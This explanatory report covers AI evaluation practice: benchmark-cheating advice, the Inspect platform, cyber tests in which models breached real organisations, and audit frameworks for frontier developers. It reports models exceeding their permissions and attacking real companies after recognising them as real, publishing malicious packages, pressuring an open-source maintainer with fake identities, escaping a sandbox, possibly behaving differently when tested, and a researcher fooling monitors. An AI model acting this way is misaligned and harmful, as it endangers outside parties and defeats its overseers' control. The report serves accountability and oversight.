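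METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. But if a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release cannot show which is true and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An embedded evaluator could, for example, compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the company's daily work.

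### The guidance from the network, OpenAI and CAISI

Three organisations have published advice on these problems. CAISI's advice consists of its recommendations on cheating and a draft guide to benchmarks that it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

| | International network | OpenAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Automated tests of models | Tests of frontier models that use tools, and of their safeguards | Automated benchmarks, with separate advice on cheating |
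| Advice on cheating | Limit internet access, isolate the test and scan transcripts | Report which successes the evaluator disqualified and how much depends on them | Close loopholes, state the rules, and discard cheated runs or mark them as failures |
| Left open | Agents, red teaming, trials with people, interpretation of results | Tests for misalignment | Other kinds of evaluation, and common rules on internet access |

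All three ask evaluators to decide what they are testing before they begin, report the test conditions and look beyond the final score. The network based its guide partly on CAISI's draft, so this agreement is not fully independent. But OpenAI reached similar conclusions as a company under assessment, and its advice to test models with better tools and larger budgets will tend to make its own models look more dangerous. Its request that evaluators run at least one baseline with Codex is more self-interested, though it makes sense where customers will use the model through Codex.

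Advice on how to score a model that cheats is less settled. CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard the affected runs if cheating is rare and automatically mark them as failures if it is common. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these methods gave results of 71 hours and 11 hours respectively. OpenAI shows how much the result depends on the method, which is safer, but a regulator with a fixed limit would still have to choose one method.

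The network's guide also leaves out tests of agents, where these problems are worst. Agents have more opportunities to cheat than models that answer single questions, and their results depend more on the harness. The network refers evaluators to other guides for agents, and the AI Security Institute reports that the network's members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, offers a four-stage method for designing assessments of many kinds of system, including agents.

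Small assessors may not be able to afford all the recommended checks, and the network says it remains an open question which ones they should do first. Reading a sample of transcripts seems a good place to start, since it can reveal refusals, broken tasks and cheating at the same time.

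## Testing platforms and their containment

A testing platform is the software, and sometimes the computers, on which an assessor runs tests and records the results. It differs from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with scoring rules, and from a harness, which gives the tested model its tools, instructions and memory. One platform can run many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists benchmarks that run on its platform, Inspect. They include APPS, which has 5,000 programming problems, and AlgoTune, which has 154 problems in which a model must write faster code.

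A platform for testing agents also needs a sandbox. The strength of the sandbox matters far more when the assessor has told the model to break into a computer than when the model only answers exam questions.

### One run through Inspect

The institute released Inspect as open-source software in 2024, so anyone can install it. The software's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, describes three main components of an evaluation: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Tests of agents add tools and a sandbox. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find secret text on a practice computer, uses all five.

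Each row of the dataset has an input, which describes the challenge to the model, and a target, which is the secret text or "flag". The solver takes the input and produces an answer. The simplest solver sends the model a prompt and collects its reply, but this exercise needs an agent that works in a loop. The model reasons about what to do, takes an action, receives the result and starts again. The solver therefore performs most of the functions of a harness.

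In the institute's example, the agent has two tools, a command line and a to-do list. The model can't run commands itself. It sends a request to Inspect, which runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output. An assessor can also set an approval policy that requires permission before certain requests are carried out.

When the model submits an answer, the scorer checks whether it contains the flag. Inspect then writes a log of the run, which the assessor can read step by step in a viewer.

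Small settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, affect the score. The example allows three attempts at each challenge. A model with an independent 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve about 66 per cent of the challenges. A second assessor who allowed only one attempt would give the same model a score of about 30 per cent.

Inspect makes such differences easier to find because the settings are part of the evaluation's code. The assessor can test another company's model by changing only the model's name in one command. A person can also attempt the tasks through Inspect, which gives the assessor a human result for comparison. But Inspect doesn't show whether the tasks are a valid measure of hacking ability, and the assessor still decides what the sandbox can connect to.

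### Platforms for other problems

Inspect doesn't keep test questions secret from a developer that runs the model on its own computers. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it describes as a neutral third-party host for tests on hidden data (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits an original dataset that others can't access, with a task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model for testing. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with the model's name and a measure of uncertainty.

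Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

AITE does not test security yet. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image-based tasks: controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures (641 trials), checking variations in the human genome (10,000 trials), and recognising public-safety events (3,000 trials). NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as focused on safety analysis, which doesn't fit these tasks. The design would suit security work, though. For example, a bank could submit real fraudulent emails that it can't publish and learn which models recognise them.

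Singapore's tools test systems that are closer to the products customers use. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released AI Verify in 2022, mainly for models that classify or predict from tables and images. It combines technical tests, such as those for fairness and robustness, with checks on a company's processes. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, tests applications built on large language models, using benchmarks and red teaming. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the agency set up, maintains both tools as open-source software. A company can run either tool on its own product, so the result is third-party evidence only if an outsider ran the test.

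The AI Security Institute summarises advice from its Singaporean counterpart on how to test systems, which includes building realistic environments and choosing metrics that cover both the result and how the system reached it. For the invented mail assistant, a tester would fill the mailbox with an ordinary mix of files, including spreadsheets, then check whether the filter had read each file and whether a message had leaked. A test that recorded only leaks might miss the broken filter if the model happened to ignore the hidden instructions during the test.

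Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, let an assessor measure long attacks without targeting a real company. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, built one range around a malicious employee of a medium-sized company who wants data from its main database. The model has to explore the network, gain access, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Assessors can use a range to test a model only against the computers and defences its builders included.

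The results of these tests are hard to compare because evaluators publish them in different forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) proposes a common record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. The record draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared format with converters for Inspect and other frameworks, and gives the full path from each score to its origin. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH is its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

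The researchers applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. These gaps are difficult to explain because 96.5 per cent of the results, counted by model, benchmark and measure, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A shared format makes such disagreements visible, but someone still has to rerun the tests to find out which score is right.

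| Platform or format | Problem it addresses | Host | Who may use it | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Building and repeating evaluations | Whoever installs it | Anyone | Whether the chosen tasks are valid |
| AITE | Models that have already seen the questions | NIST | Anyone who accepts its rules | Security, with its present tasks |
| AI Verify and Moonshot | Risks in models and the applications built on them | Whoever installs them | Anyone | How a developer protects its model weights |
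| Cyber ranges | Long attacks without a real victim | The evaluator or developer | Usually invited testers | Defences that the range leaves out |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores without the details needed to compare them | A coalition of researchers | Readers and contributors of results | Anything directly, since it only records results |

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents at three organisations, all during tests on Irregular's platform.

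Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company had noticed. The models used basic methods and usually treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The three incidents differed in severity and in how the models reacted to signs that the targets were real:

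- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that this might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
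- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly cautions against reading much into this. The three incidents were not a controlled comparison, because the models faced different targets and clues.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident that the first search, in July, had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same evaluation partner. The July search had relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged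 in the first stage, and found no further case of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, but it could also have missed an incident.

Other developers had used the same platform. In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had breached another company after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model changed the breached company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. These cases were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox.

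Google's case became public last. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular told Google in late July. According to ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google informed the companies and federal authorities but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Google argued that the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised the mistake. It compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because these three companies hadn't invited the attempts or set rules for them, as a company offering a bug bounty does.

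Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures stem from one underlying issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario. One critic told The Record that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Anthropic's account supports the critic, because it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The difference matters for prevention because a better check of the fictional company's name might have prevented the attack on the real company with that name, but not the malicious package. Closing the internet connection would have stopped both.

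### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July exercise that compared two cyber ranges by testing seven models over 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

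About 21 per cent of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with 3 per cent of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the difference between the models. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent, and most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity.

Follow-up tests give better evidence about the models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the exercise from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Each replay began after the original agent had failed to solve the task by ordinary means, so the 83 per cent should not be taken as the expected rate in a fresh test. But all four models started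 under similar conditions, so the comparison suggests that Mythos 5 was more inclined to act outside the limits of the test. The institute also found that Mythos 5 often continued after testers told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. The reports mostly describe the testers' own mistakes, which would be unusual in publicity. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

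### How the failures happened

The incidents share several causes. The testers had removed the safeguards used in the public versions, as capability tests require, so the surrounding environment had to provide the protection. In Irregular's tests, both Irregular and the developers had incomplete information about that environment. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said that they had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

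The instructions to the models were also incomplete. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and the UK institute had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the institute's tasks contained an error that made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, although some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

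Finally, no one was monitoring closely enough to catch the incidents early. The UK institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's first known incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

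Reading a random sample of transcripts would probably not have helped. If Anthropic's staff had read 300 of the 141,006, they would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing any of the six runs. Automated monitoring is difficult because, as Irregular points out, nearly everything a model does in a cyber test looks like an attack. Monitoring where the traffic goes is easier. The test only calls for break-ins at addresses inside the range, so any attempt on an address outside it is a reason to stop the run.

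### Realism and risk

Irregular argues that tests sometimes need a controlled internet connection, since real attackers use the internet and a range without it represents the threat less accurately. The argument has some force, because a model that could break into a company only by looking up how an unfamiliar program works might appear harmless in an offline test, and its developer might then release it without enough protection.

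The risk adds up because testers run many simulations. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and that testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a series of 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours, which makes careful preparation harder.

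Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that cutting off a tested model's internet access is part of "basic control measures." He is clearly right about Irregular's tests, because the models were not supposed to have a connection, but this leaves open what to do when the assessor wants the model to have one.

Most agents need the internet for tools and documentation. A tester can put copies of these inside the sandbox, which provides much of the benefit of the internet without an open connection. CAISI's rule for cyber tests, which lets models visit only approved sites, is more flexible, but a tester might well approve GitHub and the public software registry, where the two most elaborate incidents took place. The models did harm, or tried to, by publishing material there, so models should only be able to download from approved sites.

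Some tests would still need internet access. An assessor could run 950 of 1,000 simulations offline and the other 50 with a restricted connection while someone watches each one. That would give a rough idea of how much internet access improves the model's performance. It would also keep the runs that could hurt anyone few enough for people to supervise.

Realism creates another problem that a better network wouldn't fix. Evaluators make practice companies look real so that models don't recognise the test. A model that has seen many convincing imitations therefore has some reason to mistake a real company for one, especially when its instructions say that it has no internet access. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Testers should all give clear instructions, which take little effort to write.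 But the UK follow-up suggests that a model may ignore what it learns about its target, so the sandbox has to contain the model even when that happens.

### What developers and evaluators changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that evaluations that could reach the internet remained suspended while the company reviewed its testing infrastructure. Anthropic also promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more strictly, and arranged for METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts.

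Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and, according to Semafor, won't restore it until it has a new process for containing them. It plans to document the setup of each test with its customers and to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone could register a real website under the same name. It is also expanding manual review and has promised a public paper on good practice.

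The UK institute is extending the detailed network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test, which was previously allowed by default. New monitoring will be able to block actions during a test, and extra checks should catch tasks that agents can't solve by the intended route. The institute is also auditing its past evaluations, and METR is to carry out an independent review.

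METR (2026) also ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. This result should count as provisional, given Anthropic's experience with its first scan.

Most of these changes are sensible, and the network controls probably matter most because they work even if the model, the prompt and the monitoring all fail. So far the changes are mainly promises by the organisations that made the mistakes. An outside tester could easily check the network controls by running a harmless program in the sandbox to see whether it can reach a computer outside.

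### Who is answerable for damage

Nobody has publicly accepted liability for the damage. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone," but this refers to repairs and does not admit legal fault. Irregular attributes the clash of names to a human oversight. Neither company mentions compensation in its account, although Anthropic says it is helping the organisations it reached to repair the damage.

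Both the developer and the evaluator had a chance to prevent the incidents. In Anthropic's case, the developer supplied a model without its usual safeguards and told it that it had no internet access. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional name. Either could have tested the connection before the first run. A contract between them could settle which one pays, but the companies that the models attacked would not be party to it and had no say in the risk. It would be fairer to let victims claim from either one and leave the two to divide the cost.

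Victims can't make a claim unless they know what happened, and they depend on the tester to tell them. Anthropic had still not managed to reach one of its three victims when it published its disclosure. Testers also have a duty to inform other developers. If Google had published its case in July, other developers would have had more reason to check their own tests, though Irregular had already alerted the developers it worked with by then.

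Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter on the Meta case, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and requesting federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules would take time. In the meantime, a developer and an evaluator could agree in writing before each test who checks the network, who watches the runs and can stop them, who informs anyone affected, and who pays. The UK institute would need a similar plan for its own tests, and the government would be the obvious party to pay.

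## Levels of assurance and the assessment of whole companies

Even a valid test in a secure sandbox covers only the system the assessor tested, and a frontier developer has many others. Brundage and colleagues mention research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They describe four ways a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company.

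Suppose the developer of the invented mail assistant repairs the spreadsheet fault, and a new round of attacks all fail. The company could still be a serious risk for any of these reasons:

- It has a more dangerous system that nobody tested, such as an internal coding agent that can change the company's own servers.
- The assistant changes after the test. A new tool or a looser filter could bring the fault back, even with the same model.
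- Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. An assistant that only writes drafts might pass its test, and so might a scheduler that sends whatever is in the drafts folder. Together they could send a stranger anything that a hidden instruction had put into a draft.
- The product is secure but the training servers are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the product's filters. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

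An auditor who examines the whole company can look for these problems. The company's computing records, for example, may reveal systems that nobody mentioned. If a company with 100,000 AI chips could account for only 97 per cent of their use in a year, the missing 3 per cent would equal 12,000 chips running for three months. The gap might reflect poor record-keeping or the training of a model unknown to the auditor. Interviews and decision records can show whether the safety team has ever managed to delay a launch.

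A company-wide audit still needs tests of individual systems, and a customer choosing between two assistants may learn more from those tests than from the audit.

### Four kinds of risk and eight principles

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and it covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. They leave out slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Emotional dependence is outside all three meanings of "security" described at the start, so a security assessment could reasonably omit it.

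Their eight principles for auditing are:

1. Cover all four kinds of risk.
2. Examine the company as a whole.
3. State the level of assurance.
4. Give auditors deep access under secure conditions.
5. Keep the findings up to date.
6. Use independent experts.
7. Follow a rigorous process that another auditor could reproduce.
8. Report the results clearly.

Keeping findings up to date means checking different things at different intervals. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch continuously for changes in a product. However, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit.

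### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades how much confidence an audit justifies. It is broader than the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, which describe only what an evaluator is allowed to examine.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration and rough cost | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
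| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Partial view of model internals, extensive records, and interviews across several teams | Months; $1 million or more | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company | Full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Nobody yet, apart from pilots at leading companies |
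| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its chips and premises | As AAL-3, with inspections at short notice and records that reveal tampering | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody yet, apart from later pilots |

Brundage and colleagues count a developer as "frontier" if its systems are no more than a year behind the best. The most advanced group might, for example, include any company that had come within three months of the best during the past year. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

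At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It could have discovered the mail assistant's spreadsheet fault, but probably not whether staff already knew about it.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the developer's tests, compare its policies with its release records and check that customers are using the model that was tested. These checks can rule out carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they sample. If a manager had approved the release of the mail assistant despite the fault, the auditors might find the record. They could still miss a secret project or a long-running effort to conceal something.

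AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment and any major undisclosed training run. A developer could deceive them only with great skill, for example by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is designed to assess a developer that uses every opportunity to cheat. Several separately chosen teams check one another's work and test samples of the company's chips for tampering. They aim to detect even small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-4 still could not rule out an entirely new method of evasion.

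A high assurance level means that an audit's findings can be trusted, whether or not they favor the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels. Six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, one for each company that signed the White House accord, would cost $6 million. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would collect at least $10 million from each company. The AAL proposal's lead author, Brundage, has some interest in its success because he runs AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says that the institute plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's regular auditor.

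### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long used a simpler scale to grade their conclusions. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains the two grades in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. For limited assurance, the practitioner reports whether they noticed anything that suggests a material error. For reasonable assurance, which requires more evidence, the practitioner gives an opinion that the claim is correct.

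For the mail assistant, a limited-assurance conclusion might be "we found nothing to suggest that the filter misses any type of file." A reasonable-assurance conclusion might be "in our opinion, the filter reads every type of file on this list," and a customer could rely on it more.

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for it is also worded negatively: the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The higher levels match the accounting grades less closely. Even a good financial audit can miss fraud, whereas AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined deception, an idea Brundage and colleagues took from the verification of arms-control treaties.

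The AALs also combine the breadth of an audit with the confidence it justifies, whereas accountants treat the two separately. For example, an assessor could become almost certain within a day that the mail filter reads spreadsheet comments, but the audit would be AAL-1 at most because of its narrow scope and short duration. A report should therefore give the assessor's confidence in each important claim as well as an overall level.

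Brown thinks the AI field should use the existing assurance profession rather than invent a new one. His main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audits on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, large accounting firms could check the platforms' procedures, but the field struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were few agreed criteria. He says his company lobbied for this approach, but his account of the weakness is credible because it counts partly against his own case. A developer that bought "reasonable assurance" would still need someone to decide what attack success rate is acceptable.

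### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is one of the closest things so far to an assessment of whole companies. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

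METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. METR tested agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own computers. Agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To judge whether agents would try to cause harm, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish a hard task, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

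METR also tested whether the companies would notice a misbehaving AI. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, because they do most of their difficult reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

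METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a serious attempt to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The report fits best between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered unreleased models and internal use at four companies, and the test inside Anthropic produced direct evidence about a safeguard. These are features of a higher level. But METR studied only the loss of control over AI, not the theft of weights or misuse by customers. Some of its reasoning also relied on the companies' statements, including assurances that they had not deliberately trained models to make the models' reasoning look readable. The work took place in February and March 2026, a short time to assess four companies.

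METR's report is more useful for judging the industry than for choosing a supplier. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies, because METR did not attribute some of the information to a particular developer. This may have made the companies more willing to share that information.

METR thinks regular assessments of a company are a much more promising way to assess the risk of loss of control than an assessment of each model at its release. The Hugging Face break-in, during an internal test, supports this view. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents, the strength of their controls and the speed of AI research.

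### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews, METR assesses arguments that Anthropic has already made. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined and agreed with the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of their co-authors worked at METR, so they were not entirely neutral, but AAL-1 is the lowest grade they could have given the review.

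In March 2026, METR (2026) reached the same overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 after reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, but it was less satisfied with the supporting arguments. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

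The next review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this evidence.

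The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have seemed to rule out a risk that everyone considered substantial. Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR noted in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct this.

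METR also objected to the argument itself. If AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction of research, progress might speed up dangerously even though AI had not fully automated the work.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR had measured the model's abilities itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. That public record helped a review in May, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model in February. It would also be unavailable for a model that the company used only internally.

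The research review belongs at AAL-1. It covered one type of risk from one model and its weaker predecessors, took about seven weeks, and depended on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not and made no redactions. Even so, METR's criticism shows that an AAL-1 review can give readers reason to question a company's evidence. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had little reason to doubt the survey's unanimous result.

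### A framework for ordinary AI systems

Most organisations that use AI do not train frontier models and could not justify a $1 million audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a more modest method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They use "audit" more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues, to mean a check of a system's results, usually after launch. They use "assurance" for an assessment that also covers how developers built the system, can begin much earlier and is meant to help them improve it.

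The prototype has four parts. One table shows who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. A set of interview questions helps the assessor find out whether those people did their jobs. A second table describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor grades the system against it. The fourth part is a template for reporting the findings and recommendations.

The researchers tried the method on a tool that labels business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, suggested that the method could work in quite different organisations, and showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. This is early evidence, because the researchers applied the method themselves and do not claim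 to have shown that better procedures cause better results. A trial by assessors who had not helped to design the method would be more convincing.

The method includes people whom an audit of a frontier developer could easily miss. For the housing tool, they include the staff who use its recommendations and the applicants affected by them. An applicant might know that the agency's records list a former address, which no test of the model would reveal. But the method depends on honest interviews, so it would be a poor way to uncover a hidden training run.

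The two approaches can work together. If the housing tool used a frontier model, a local assessor could examine the agency's data and decisions but not the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the agency would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model.

### Whether one auditor should produce and judge the evidence

Buck objects that proposals such as Brundage and colleagues' combine the job of producing evidence, for example by attacking a filter or trying to break into a server, with the job of judging what all the evidence implies about the company's overall risk. He suspects that these jobs require quite different skills, and that the company will supply most of the relevant facts and outsiders only a small part. He therefore sees little benefit in having the same organisation test a company's network and write the overall assessment.

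Someone who designed a test may be slow to recognise its faults, which is another reason to separate the jobs, though he does not emphasise it. The rules for product certifiers already separate the evaluation from the final decision.

Brundage and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but their paper allows for a division of labour. A lead auditor would coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the final conclusion. If another firm tested the company's information security, the lead auditor would need to see that firm's findings and check for gaps between its work and the rest of the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility can become unclear when several organisations are involved. ISAE 3000 is also flexible, since it lets a practitioner either measure something directly or give an opinion on another party's measurements.

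METR's research review suggests that judging a company's evidence should not be separated too far from running experiments and tests. METR doubted the staff survey partly because its own experiments had shown how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work, and its own tests of the model helped it reach a conclusion when Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. An assessor without that experience might have accepted the survey, or rejected it and had no other evidence to use.

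Buck's argument therefore supports using separate teams, and often separate organisations, but the judge still needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test and enough authority to order another. Without that authority, the company could control the conclusion by choosing which evidence to produce.

### Whether anyone can reach the highest level

A simpler objection to AAL-4 is that nobody can do it yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon.

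The hardest problem is proving that the evidence shown to auditors leaves nothing out. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor could read thousands of genuine documents without finding any sign of it. Auditors must also keep checking, because a company can switch off a safeguard minutes after they have checked it. The information that would reassure a suspicious outsider is often what the company most needs to keep secret.

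In response, Brundage and colleagues propose a research programme and early pilots at the leading companies. Some of the methods are simple, such as rewards for employees who report hidden computing power. Others are more technical, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might use one to show that customers were using the model the auditor had tested, while keeping the weights private. Such proofs still take too much computing power for large-scale use. They would also cover only the systems that the company entered into the process, so auditors would need another way to find a model running on undeclared chips.

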